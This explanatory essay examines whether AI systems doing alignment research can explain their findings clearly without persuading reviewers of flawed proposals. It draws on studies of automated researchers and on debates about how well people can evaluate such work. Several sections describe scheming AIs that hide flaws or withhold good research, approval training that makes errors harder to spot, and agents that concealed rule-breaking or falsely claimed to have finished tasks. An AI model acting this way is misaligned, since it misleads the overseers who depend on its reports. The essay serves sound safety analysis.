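# Clear explanation and persuasion in AI systems that communicate research

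## Why an AI that explains research well might also mislead

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and AI developers have begun to hand parts of it to AI systems. Suppose one of these systems gives a research team a ten-page plan for training the developer's next model to stop hiding its mistakes. The plan includes a proposed cause, citations to earlier work, a training method and answers to the obvious objections. It is an alignment proposal, meaning a plan or argument for aligning an AI system that someone offers for others to accept and act on. The team has a week to decide whether to build on it. They didn't write it and can't repeat every step behind it in that time, so they will have to judge it largely by reading it.

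In 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, that planned to build a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem (Leike discusses the plan in episode 24 of the podcast AXRP, 2023). The usual reason for automating alignment research is speed. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that making superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safe may take an enormous amount of difficult work, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. If AI speeds up the work of making AI more capable while safety work still waits for people, the people will probably run out of time.

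AI agents already do some of this research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults of AI systems, such as deception and caving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Each agent spent up to 48 hours proposing, testing and refining training methods. Experienced human researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the best agent method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a fair contest, because the humans could not revise their ideas and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. They take it as evidence about scale, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and they paid the human researchers $150 an hour.

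The agents produced far more methods than anyone could inspect by rerunning them, so Chen and colleagues required the agents to write a "mini-paper" for each method before seeing any result. It covered the motivation, related work, training objective and data, so that a person could understand the method and perhaps check or extend it. A method that works is of little use if nobody understands it, because nobody can say which part of it produces the effect, whether it will carry over to a different model, or what to change when it fails.

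In that study, tests with fixed scores decided whether a method worked, so the decision did not depend on the write-up. Many alignment proposals have no such test. In a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what experiments on a weak, safe model imply about a stronger one. They expect that as automation advances, the human role will resemble that of a funding body assessing the results of its grants. Reviewers in that position depend heavily on the explanations they are given.

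An AI that does useful alignment research has to explain its findings well. It has to find examples that make a method clear, anticipate the reader's doubts and leave out distracting detail. The worry is that the same abilities could make a flawed method equally convincing. If explaining and misleading depend on the same skill, a developer cannot make the AI a more useful researcher without also increasing the risk that it misleads, or reduce that risk without making it less useful.

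Carlsmith gives the example of a murder suspect who tells the police a detailed, consistent story about the night of the crime. The investigator believes him partly because few people could invent a story that good. A superintelligence could invent one, so detail and consistency would no longer be much evidence that the story was true. Readers of research make a similar inference when a colleague gives them ten clear pages. The pages suggest that the colleague understood the problem, because most people find it hard to write clearly about something that does not work.

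### Clarity, persuasiveness and manipulation

An explanation is clear, or "legible" as AI researchers also call it, if it lets readers tell whether its claim is right. Experimenters measure clarity by how accurately readers judge. This is narrower than the everyday sense of "clear", which means easy to follow, so a clear explanation of a flawed proposal helps readers reject it. A text or conversation is persuasive if it moves people toward a claim, whether or not the claim is true. An explanation can be both clear and persuasive, as a good proof is.

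Manipulation influences people by bypassing their judgement instead of informing it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats it as a harmful part of persuasion and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), the typical methods are hiding one's intentions and playing on emotion. The boundary is harder to find in practice, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that researchers disagree about how to separate manipulation from legitimate influence. For example, if the AI left a failed experiment out of the ten-page proposal, it may have been manipulating its readers or only keeping to the page limit.

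A reader's feeling of having understood a proposal is a poor guide to its clarity. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants received explanations of an AI's decisions, some more correct than others, and then had to predict its decisions themselves. When the explanations were fully correct, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI works. When the explanations were only 70% or 55% correct, 40% and 37% still agreed, although participants' predictions were substantially worse. Averaged across conditions, participants' ratings of their own understanding correlated with their accuracy at .24 or less, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

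People overrated their understanding long before AI. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts the classic work of Rozenblit and Keil, whose participants felt sure they knew how a bicycle or a zipper works until they had to explain it in detail. AI makes it easy to produce text that gives readers this feeling. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that readers found an AI's reasoning traces, the text a model writes on the way to its answer, the least helpful for understanding how it reached that answer. They rated highest the explanations that the experimenters had generated afterwards, independently of that reasoning. Readers who found a trace helpful also tended to believe the answer, without a matching increase in accuracy.

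A reader's feeling of understanding is somewhat connected to how persuasive an explanation is. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that participants felt they understood more when AI-written text was added to pictures meant to explain an AI's decisions, and that this feeling helped account for a rise in their trust. But trusting an AI is different from accepting a particular claim, and a reader who fully understands an argument may reject it because they understand it. People also often fail to notice manipulation, so a manipulated reader can feel as well informed as anyone.

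*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points to evidence that explanations can improve people's self-assessment when they show where the reader's reasoning differs from the AI's. But to find out whether a given explanation has this effect, someone has to test readers on claims already known to be true or false.

### Counting what reviewers accept

In this example with invented numbers, an AI produces 100 alignment proposals, of which 20 are sound and 80 are flawed. Reviewers accept or reject each one under three conditions: with only the proposal, with a clear explanation, and with an explanation that is merely persuasive.

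| What reviewers have | Sound proposals they accept (of 20) | Flawed proposals they accept (of 80) | Total they accept | Sound share of that total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare proposal | 12 (60%) | 24 (30%) | 36 | 33% |
| Clear explanation | 18 (90%) | 8 (10%) | 26 | 69% |
| Merely persuasive explanation | 18 (90%) | 64 (80%) | 82 | 22% |

Both explanations raise reviewers' acceptance of sound proposals from 60% to 90%, so a developer who tested the AI only on proposals already known to be good would have no reason to prefer one to the other. The explanations differ in their false acceptance rate, the share of flawed proposals that reviewers accept as right, which is 10% with the clear explanation and 80% with the persuasive one. With the persuasive explanation, 22% of the proposals reviewers accept are sound, compared with 20% if they had accepted everything unread, and they would have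 done better with no explanation.

In the table, the odds that an accepted proposal is sound equal the odds before review (20 to 80, or 0.25) multiplied by the ratio of the acceptance rate for sound proposals to the false acceptance rate. That ratio is 2 for unaided reviewers (60% over 30%), 9 for reviewers with the clear explanation, and 1.125 for reviewers with the persuasive one. Persuasion that raises acceptance of all proposals alike pushes the ratio toward 1, where review no longer improves the odds.

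The rule also shows that the damage can be hard to notice when most proposals are sound. Suppose 80 of the 100 proposals are sound and the acceptance rates stay the same. With the persuasive explanation, 82% of accepted proposals are sound, compared with 89% for unaided reviewers, and a team would need careful records to notice the difference.

Eight flawed proposals get through even with the clear explanation, and in alignment one may be too many. Carlsmith observes that when an error gets into AI capabilities work, a training run fails and the developer tries again, but a critical flaw in a safety case (the argument that a system is safe to use) might leave no chance to try again.

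### Deceiving on purpose and being selected for approval

An AI could write merely persuasive explanations because it intends to deceive. Bowkis and colleagues call an AI scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. A scheming AI might know exactly where the flaw in its proposal lies and write around it. Carlsmith compares this to a manager whose checks catch an employee's honest bugs but miss the ones the employee is trying to hide. A schemer could also do harm without writing anything false, by withholding good research it could do.

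The same kind of text can arise without any such intent. Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs or compare pairs of them, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. The developer then adjusts the first model over many rounds to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. This rewards whatever raters like, which is mostly good work when they can tell good work from bad. Bowkis and colleagues argue that on hard-to-supervise tasks, raters' approval does not reliably indicate correctness, and the errors that survive are the ones reviewers tend to miss.

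In the invented example, a reward of one point for each acceptance gives the persuasive explanation 82 points and the clear one 26. The model does not need to detect that 64 of the 82 accepted proposals are flawed to earn the higher score. If the reward instead adds a point for each sound proposal accepted and subtracts one for each flawed proposal accepted, the clear explanation scores 10 and the persuasive one −46. So approval training does not have to favour persuasion, but the corrected score requires someone to know which proposals are sound, which is what the team is trying to find out. Selection for approval can also happen outside training, for instance when a team keeps the drafts it likes and discards the rest.

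The two cases call for different precautions. An AI that was only selected for approval has no hidden plan to uncover, and it might truthfully deny having one. Its good behaviour on tasks people can check does not show that it will do well on tasks they cannot, because approval tracks correctness only on the first kind. Researchers can still study how its behaviour carries over from easier tasks to harder ones, and Carlsmith thinks such study can be very powerful when the AI is not scheming. Bowkis and colleagues are more doubtful, because nobody can directly measure this for a task whose results nobody can evaluate. A schemer is harder to study because, as Carlsmith notes, it could interfere with the evidence about how it will behave elsewhere.

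Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs for cheating. In some of these, the agent hid that it had broken a rule, for example by using test data, so that its method would pass an automated review. The agent did this to get a better score, with no sign of any larger objective, but a reviewer who had only the write-up would have been misled as badly as if the agent had one.

### Useful enough to help and still manageable

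Hopes for automated alignment research rest on AI becoming very useful before it becomes unmanageable. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* uses "sweet spot" for the zone in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically, if people can draw that capability out of them, but cannot disempower humanity, given the safeguards around them. Carlsmith is not certain that such a zone exists or that it would last long. He adds that it may fall in different places for different tasks, and that better safeguards can widen it.

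When people must read and judge an AI's research, the AI has to explain its work well enough for them to act on it, but not persuade so well that their review stops filtering out flawed proposals. If clarity and persuasiveness always increase together, the range of ability that meets both conditions may be narrow, and an AI could move past it without reviewers noticing. Developers can widen that range if they can improve clarity while limiting persuasiveness.

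Carlsmith considers the hardest case, in which people try to get safe research out of an AI that may be scheming. They would need checks strong enough to confirm that the work is good and free of sabotage, ways to draw out the AI's full ability, and safeguards that block its other dangerous options, including manipulating the people around it. Manipulation is especially hard to block here because the AI would deliver any manipulation in the same text as its research.

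Whether clear explanation can be separated from persuasion is partly an empirical question. Can experimenters measure the two separately, so that a team knows whether an AI's explanations are clear or just persuasive? Can developers train a model to explain more clearly without also making it better at getting flawed proposals accepted? Can they limit a model's persuasiveness while keeping its explanations good enough to act on?

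## The case that explaining and persuading are one skill

If explaining and persuading are one skill, the answer to all three questions is no. Readers can judge a proposal only by how it looks to them, and they respond to the same things whether it is sound or flawed. An AI that has learned what makes a sound proposal look right has therefore also learned what makes a flawed one look right. Unless readers can also run a decisive test, they may have no way to tell a sound proposal from a flawed one.

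Few people say in these words that explaining and persuading are one skill. The view's best defenders argue about a slightly different question, whether people can evaluate alignment work at all. The claim about skill follows from theirs because reviewers who cannot tell sound proposals from flawed ones cannot reward an AI for explaining rather than persuading.

### Counting ten-page documents

In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Jan Leike proposed that researchers need not solve alignment once and for all. They could build an AI system good enough to help them find better alignment techniques, and go on from there. The plan relies on alignment work being easier to evaluate than to produce. The alignment researcher John Wentworth disputed this in a discussion on the forum LessWrong. He argued that training an AI to produce strategies that look promising to a reviewer also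 rewards it for strategies that fool the reviewer. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises for it.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and was sympathetic to Leike's plan, asked Wentworth whether he expected AI systems to be unusually good at persuasion, or whether he thought even a human would find it easier to write a convincing bad proposal than a good one.

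Wentworth answered with a counting argument. Of all possible ten-page documents, some would look to a given reviewer like good alignment proposals. Those that are in fact good must meet one more complicated condition, and in a space this large each such condition shrinks the number of candidates exponentially. So almost every document that looks good to the reviewer is bad. Wentworth added that giving the reviewer assistance makes little difference to the argument.

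Another participant in the discussion put guessed figures on a similar argument. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of 10,000 bits. Perhaps 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them are coherent English, 2²⁰⁰ are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ are correct. The reviewer is extremely picky, accepting only one coherent text in 2⁸⁰⁰, but only one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the accepted texts (roughly one in 10³⁰) is correct. Choosing more carefully by appearance doesn't help, because all the accepted texts already look good, so something else has to select for truth.

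The same participant guessed that more time would help somewhat. There might be 2³⁰⁰ proposals that would persuade a reviewer in a training loop, 2²⁵⁰ that would persuade an expert with a day to think, and 2¹⁵⁰ that would persuade an expert with five years. But if 2¹⁰⁰ proposals are correct, only about one in 10¹⁵ of those that persuade even the expert with five years would be correct.

### Does the count apply to human authors?

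Christiano objected that the argument applies equally to people. If it worked, almost all human writing meant to look like good alignment research would be persuasive and bad, which he thought was "kind of true and kind of not true". The count also comes out the same however able the author is, which he took as a sign that it misses the main considerations. He thought people would get better estimates by imagining they were delegating the work to sociopaths.

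He is right that the count can't settle the question, because nobody writes by picking at random from all the documents that would impress a reviewer. Most texts that would pass for a proof at a quick look presumably contain a mistake, since one wrong step is enough, yet mathematicians do not mostly publish false theorems. The answer depends on how much more likely an author is to produce a given good document than a given bad one. With the guessed figures, an author would have to favour each correct proposal over each incorrect one by a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰ to be right half the time. The participant who supplied the figures thought that truth-seeking people do something like this, because they consider only a tiny part of the space of persuasive ideas, and most of that part is true.

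Wentworth thought someone writing a proposal has an advantage over an AI, because they have some access to the thinking that produced it and can trust that process as well as the output. People who are good at showing how they think can extend some of this trust to an audience that knows what to look for, because a whole line of thought is harder for a human to fake than a conclusion. Wentworth doubted that this carries over to AI. An AI's actual thinking may be very unlike ours, and then it could be easier for the AI to make up reasoning that a human can follow than to reason that way.

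If he is right, readers can no longer take a clear series of steps as a sign of careful thought, because the AI could have found the method some other way and written the steps afterwards. The steps might still be valid, and a reader who can check each one is no worse off.

Christiano was not convinced, because he thought that whether handing alignment work to machines is easier than doing it depends on how well people can evaluate claims about alignment. An argument that reaches the same conclusion at every level of evaluation skill short of near-perfection therefore had to be wrong. Wentworth agreed that their disagreement depended on this point, and they left it unresolved. Christiano accepted that fooling people is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but he expected long evaluations with informed critics to favour good work.

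Other participants looked for the missing selection in how an AI learns. One argued in the same thread that the worry arises only if developers train an AI on human evaluations of its research, and that an AI imitating existing alignment research would be no more misleading than that research. Human proposals contain mistakes, but another participant noted that those mistakes are unlikely to have been selected for looking safe. This is a good reply for an AI that only imitates, since it inherits the habits of people who were mostly trying to be right. Later training on human approval, however, moves a model away from those habits, and the counting argument can't be used to estimate how far.

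Leike himself strongly agreed that people will eventually find it very difficult to tell good AI-generated alignment proposals from ones that merely look good. He thought training on human approval would be enough for his plan if reviewers could at least avoid accepting bad proposals. Missing some good ones matters much less, since a developer can use more computing power to generate others. He thought it unlikely that unaided people could keep the rate of false acceptances low enough, though he did not rule it out for the first AI systems able to do useful alignment research. He put his hopes in reviewers who have AI assistance.

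### One property that nobody can check

Another reason Wentworth thought alignment was unusually hard to evaluate was that it has no robust formal definition of, say, honesty. In his view, people find it easy to check work in mathematics, physics and computer science because those fields have such definitions of the things they study. Christiano replied that even if recognising a good definition is hard, it is much easier than coming up with one.

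Another participant in the discussion worried less about definitions than about people accepting informal arguments too easily, and cited the history of cryptography and philosophy as evidence. Designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, may have taken a tenth of the effort that went into learning what a good encryption system looks like, including which attacks it must resist. Nobody has proved AES secure. Christiano held that recognising a good system is still easier than designing one, even though people make mistakes.

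Wentworth restated his position two years later in *My AI model delta compared to Christiano* (2024). He estimated that if he researched a random item in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, desk, chair or refrigerator, he would usually find it was bad in ways he hadn't noticed and would have paid to fix. For example, a desk and screen may put his neck at an awkward angle that he adjusts to without thinking, and the soreness comes hours later. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that don't influence what people buy. He expects alignment work delegated to AI to go wrong in the same way, because the people delegating it don't know what to pay attention to.

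Several readers replied that Wentworth had changed the subject. They said Christiano's claim is that checking is easier than making, which can be true even when checking is hard. Finding out whether a chair is comfortable, for example, is much easier than building one. The objection to the furniture example is fair, but Wentworth's reply is harder to dismiss. He argued that delegation fails if an AI system has even one property that people need for their survival and find hard to verify. A team could judge nine-tenths of a proposal correctly and still be misled about the part that matters.

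This version of the view no longer depends on how many claims readers misjudge. It requires only one important claim on which readers' approval doesn't match the truth, even if the AI explains most of its research clearly.

### Misleading research from AI agents that are not scheming

The 2022 exchange was about what an AI might write if it were optimising for approval. Bowkis and colleagues ask what would happen if a developer used AI agents for alignment research in a fairly ordinary way. Each generation of agents works with human researchers to study how to align the next. The work ends with an estimate of how likely it is that the new agent is not scheming. If this overall safety assessment is reassuring enough, the developer deploys the new agent and puts it to work assessing its successor.

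Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agent is not scheming, so nobody is sabotaging the research. They also set aside cases where the researchers find no solution, because the developer then at least knows that it has failed. They focus on a developer that has failed but believes it has succeeded.

Some research tasks are "crisp", meaning that experts can verify success, as with a mathematical proof. Others are "fuzzy", meaning that reasonable experts may disagree about whether the output is good. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to supervise. For example, it is hard to define what makes something a picture of a bus, but anyone can tell whether a picture has a bus in it. The argument that explaining and persuading are one skill concerns the fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge, where asking more people does not help.

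They think two tasks of this kind are central to a safety assessment. One is deciding how to interpret indirect evidence about alignment. Researchers can't put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to rely on proxies such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and measurements of a model's internal activity, and judge how relevant these are. The other task is combining many pieces of evidence that may share the same weakness.

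The best supported step in the argument is that human judgement can be wrong in this way. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, without good evidence, even though nobody was deceiving them. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. They corrected the mistake because they kept testing their hypotheses against the world, and fields whose hypotheses are harder to test have a worse record. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance, since a developer could deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the mistake.

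Human researchers make errors in alignment too, so Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to think that errors by AI agents will be harder to find.

Training an AI system on reviewers' approval can make its research look better than it is, because the training leaves in place the errors that reviewers miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's report contains 100 errors and reviewers catch 80. After training, the agent no longer makes those 80, so the report has 20 errors and the reviewers find none. The finished research is no worse than before, since the reviewers would have corrected the 80 anyway. But finding 80 errors would have made them careful, and now they may conclude that there are none. The research becomes worse if training also teaches the agent to turn errors that reviewers would catch into errors that they wouldn't, for instance by wording a weak inference so that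 nobody questions it. Bowkis and colleagues think that continued training could make errors harder and harder to spot. They argue this from how approval training works. To measure it in alignment research, somebody would need a list of the errors that reviewers missed.

Experienced reviewers know what mistakes people tend to make, but an AI may make different ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that builds a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py". The model being tested may see the file name and learn what the test is for, which would ruin the test. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose that name, so a human reviewer might not look for the problem. Anyone who has read about this example can check file names, but less obvious leaks would be harder to anticipate, because models can sometimes detect who wrote a text from clues that people don't notice.

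Agents that share weights, training data and training methods are likely to make the same mistakes, so ten agents reaching the same conclusion may be weaker evidence than ten human research groups reaching it.

AI agents produce more research than people do, so an assessment may draw on far more evidence and contain more hidden connections. Reviewers may also feel pressure to read faster.

**Arguments that humans can't follow.** A solution for superintelligence might use concepts people don't have, or rules of thumb an AI picked up from huge amounts of data. No explanation could then be clear to humans, though one could still persuade them. This is the most speculative of the five reasons because it concerns AI systems and research that don't exist yet.

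Bowkis and colleagues show that AI systems already produce faulty work that looks finished. Their evidence includes convincing but false mathematical proofs and developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These examples don't establish that reviewers miss the errors, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

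### When every paper is clear and the conclusion is wrong

Combining evidence could mislead people even if each explanation is clear. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers, each with some evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If all ten depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory is wrong, they may all be wrong.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a team starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the new agent is scheming. Each of the ten papers describes a test that an honest agent always passes and a scheming agent passes half the time, and the new agent passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a schemer would pass them all about one time in a thousand, so the team should put the chance of scheming at about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a schemer would pass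 every test. The chance of scheming is then about 17%. Even if the agent also passed the tests from another hundred papers based on the same theory, the chance would not fall below one in six.

A reader could judge each of the ten papers accurately, agree with its conclusion given the theory, and still be far too confident overall. Testing each explanation's clarity separately would not reveal the problem. Bowkis and colleagues note that a team might instead ask an agent to pick the few papers that matter most, but would then have to trust the agent's choice.

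### Criticism of the argument

Bowkis and colleagues also published a summary of their paper online, and one reader replied that they had overestimated the danger of false confidence. People usually give less weight to work from someone they don't fully trust, so if researchers know that AI-generated research contains errors, but not where, they will discount all of it. Millions of AI-written papers might then change their minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones would. On this view, the main harm from the errors is wasted research, rather than people wrongly believing that an AI is safe.

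Critics who make this argument agree that reviewers are poor at telling good AI research from bad, so the dispute is over whether reviewers will realise how poor they are. If they do, persuasive explanations lose much of their force, but so do clear ones, and a developer gets little benefit from its automated researchers. There is also some reason to doubt that reviewers will discount explanations by the right amount. They would have to estimate how many errors they are missing, and an agent trained on their approval may give them fewer and fewer reasons to suspect any.

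An engineer who verifies AI systems that act in the physical world argued that part of the problem is easier to supervise than the paper suggests. Engineers in that field measure which situations a system has faced in testing and whether it behaved acceptably in each, so no single person has to judge its overall safety. The engineer admitted that this does not help with combining correlated evidence and can't establish whether a test is relevant to alignment.

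Another reader thought the paper too optimistic about what better methods of combining evidence could do. Before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts priced bundles of mortgages using correlations from a period in which house prices had only risen. Each model was reasonable given that history, but the overall result was disastrous. Combining the evidence more carefully would probably not have helped, because nobody had a reason to question the assumption they all shared.

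How much these arguments matter also depends on how much of alignment research is hard to supervise. Carlsmith thinks a lot of it resembles biology, physics or computer science, where human evaluation has a decent record, or at least a better one than in philosophy and futurism. He thinks what he calls conceptual alignment research is harder to supervise, and hopes AI systems doing the more empirical kind can help people automate the rest safely. Bowkis and colleagues would answer that experiments involve many small judgements, such as which behaviours to look for and how to present results, and that these affect the larger ones.

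They think progress on the problem is possible. Researchers could measure how well different review methods help non-experts by using tasks that are hard for a non-expert to judge but easy for an expert. They could also give agents research problems that people have already solved, as long as the solutions came out after the agents' training data ends. In both cases somebody already knows the right answer, so researchers could count how many flawed results the reviewers accept.

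## The case that checking can tell a good explanation from a persuasive one

In the 2022 discussion of Leike's plan, neither Leike nor Christiano denied that an AI could write a convincing bad proposal. They hoped that people could catch bad proposals by checking them well enough. People can spend longer on the argument and ask critics to attack it. They can also run tests whose results do not depend on how well the AI writes.

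### Time and critics

Christiano's case for long evaluations assumes critics who know about as much as the author and point out flaws. With such critics, he expected that it would quite quickly become easier to do good work than to fool people, though this would depend on the kind of work.

The ten-page plan for training a model to stop hiding its mistakes could be flawed because it only teaches the model to admit the kinds of mistakes in its training data. A reader with an hour may not think of this, but a critic with a week may ask how the model behaves on a kind of mistake the data leaves out. Someone defending the flawed plan must then report a bad result, invent a good one or explain why the question doesn't matter, and the critic can follow up on any of these. Someone defending a sound plan can just run the experiment and report the result, so more questions make a flawed plan harder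 to defend while adding little difficulty for a sound one.

This argument depends on critics being able to recognise the flaws, as some invented figures show. Suppose each critic independently has a one in five chance of finding the flaw in a proposal. A flawed proposal then gets past ten critics about 11% of the time and past thirty critics about 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that none of the critics would recognise the flaw in one flawed proposal out of ten. Thirty critics then let through about 10% of flawed proposals, and three hundred critics do no better. A team can't easily tell which situation it is in, because in both the critics eventually stop finding flaws.

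Christiano drew his evidence from other fields. In mathematics, physics and computer science, people recognise good results far more easily than they produce them, even when nobody has stated the result formally. In some fields where everything depends on complicated judgements, recognising good work is only a little easier than producing it. He thought alignment fell somewhere in the middle, with a lot of variation between its strands.

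Another participant argued that if alignment proposals were as hard to judge as to write, human researchers would also struggle to convince anyone that their own good proposals were worth using. The reply was that people may judge proposals more reliably when they come from humans trying to solve the problem than when they come from a model trained to get the highest score.

Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that anyone who thinks people could eventually solve alignment without AI already assumes that people can recognise a solution. But this shows only that people can judge research by other people. A researcher usually has good evidence that a colleague is trying to do good work, and such evidence may be harder to get about an AI. Carlsmith also notes that alignment researchers disagree about which existing research is good, so a developer who wants an AI to match the top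 human experts has to decide whose opinion of the experts to use.

### What it costs to reject good proposals

Leike considered two versions of the claim that alignment proposals are easier to evaluate than to generate. He doubted the strong version, that people without help accept almost no bad proposals. He was generally optimistic about the weaker version, that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them.

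He argues that a developer can make up for rejected good proposals by generating more, but can't make up for accepted bad ones that way. We can test this on the invented example from the start, in which 20% of the AI's proposals are sound. Each row of the table shows the results once a reviewer has accepted 18 sound proposals.

| Reviewer | Accepts of the sound | Accepts of the flawed | Proposals reviewed | Flawed ones accepted | Sound share of those accepted |
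|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a clear explanation | 90% | 10% | 100 | 8 | 69% |
| Misses more sound proposals | 30% | 10% | 300 | 24 | 43% |
| Accepts more flawed proposals | 90% | 30% | 100 | 24 | 43% |
| Is stricter about both | 30% | 1% | 300 | 2.4 | 88% |
| Accepts no flawed proposals | 5% | 0% | 1,800 | 0 | 100% |

Accepting a third as many sound proposals lowers the share of accepted proposals that are sound to 43%, as does tripling the false acceptance rate. Generating more proposals doesn't raise the share in either case, because it adds sound and flawed acceptances in the same proportion. So Leike is right only about reviewers who, when stricter, cut flawed acceptances by a larger proportion than sound ones, as in the last two rows. A stricter reviewer who can't tell which proposals are flawed accepts fewer of both kinds.

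Rejecting good proposals takes up reviewers' time as well as computing power. Someone has to review 1,800 proposals instead of 100, and if Christiano is right, the reviews have to be long. Human reviewers couldn't do this unaided for a research programme that produces thousands of results.

Carlsmith lists several ways AIs can help people evaluate a proposal. People can split the evaluation into smaller tasks and have AIs help with each, listen to AIs debate the proposal, or train AIs to imitate a slow and expensive evaluation so that they can repeat it cheaply. He doubts that these methods can make up for every gap in expertise. A large team of average crowd workers would probably fail to evaluate new string theory research, however finely they divided the task and however many AI debates they heard. He is more hopeful about AI systems that do research at the level of top human experts,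 because human evaluators would then be judging work closer to that of their peers.

Leike's weaker claim is a comparison, so it could be true even if the false acceptance rate is too high. If it is true, people's effort is better spent on checking, but a developer deciding whether to act on a particular proposal needs to know the false acceptance rate.

### Judging the author instead of the text

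Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to evaluate a piece of work. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can study the book, which he calls output-focused evaluation, or ask who wrote it, how good those professors are and who reviewed it, which he calls process-focused evaluation. Most real evaluations mix the two, and the less a reader understands string theory, the more they have to rely on the professors.

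For an AI, the process includes the model and the training that produced it. A team that can check an AI's work only in some areas wants to know whether it works equally well in the others. They could, for example, train it on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that they can still mark, which may give them some idea of how it will do on problems they can't. They can also look inside the model for signs of what it is doing. Carlsmith mentions a further possibility, training an AI to imitate a trusted researcher closely enough that people can trust it as they trust the researcher. He thinks it is an open question whether this would work, but that people could study it by observing the AI's behaviour.

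If process-focused evaluation worked well, it would be a strong answer to the counting argument, because it could show that an author favours true claims. But the evidence would come from the areas people check, and a scheming AI could behave well only in those areas.

This is part of why Carlsmith advises developers to automate the most checkable research first. He sorts research by how people evaluate it:

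- In some work there is a number to improve, such as how well a model predicts the next word of a text.
- In ordinary science, people judge whether an experiment was well designed and what it means, and they can test their interpretations with further experiments. In mathematics they can check proofs.
- In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue.

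He thinks fields do worse as they lose access to experiments and formal methods. Economists, for example, often can't run controlled experiments and have to fit theories to existing data. Once developers had automated the experimental part of alignment research, they could use the automated researchers to run very large numbers of experiments on how to evaluate the rest of that research. For instance, they could plant errors in philosophical arguments and measure which review methods catch them.

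One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that experiments depend on conceptual judgement much more than this suggests. The reader had looked up how long cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters and found two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating both experiments would only have confirmed both figures. The reader attributed the difference to a mistaken, unstated assumption about what one of the methods was measuring. Carlsmith replied that he classifies research by the tools available for evaluating it, and that once someone had proposed this explanation, people could probably test it.

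The reader answered that this works in only one direction. If an AI names an important idea that a paper is missing, people can usually check, but they can't check a claim that nothing is missing. AI-assisted review has the same serious problem, because a proposal passes when the assistants report no serious flaw. A team can reduce the problem by giving the assistants proposals with known flaws and counting how many they find, although the flaws people think to plant may be easier to find than the ones nobody has thought of.

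### Anthropic's automated researchers

In a study published in August 2026, Chen and colleagues followed something like Carlsmith's advice. They chose ten faults that public benchmarks already measure, so that they could judge by a score whether a method worked. They also withheld one benchmark for each fault from the agents.

| Fault | What the model does wrong | What the hidden benchmark used |
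|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | A new dataset in which the user keeps pushing back |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | An unfamiliar kind of disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | Tasks in which the model uses tools |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | Text-based games it had not met |
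| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Checking summaries for consistency |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not | Cases under a different regulation |
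| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | Choices between reward and ethics in games |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Questions from a new subject, science |

For each fault, four agents surveyed the literature. Five more then worked in parallel on a small open model, sharing their results on a forum and a leaderboard. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents never saw the test questions.

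A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If the untrained model scores 0.6 out of 1 and the trained model scores 0.7, the method has achieved a quarter of the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies n shares together and takes the nth root. A method that achieves 40% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 27% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving only the easy benchmarks.

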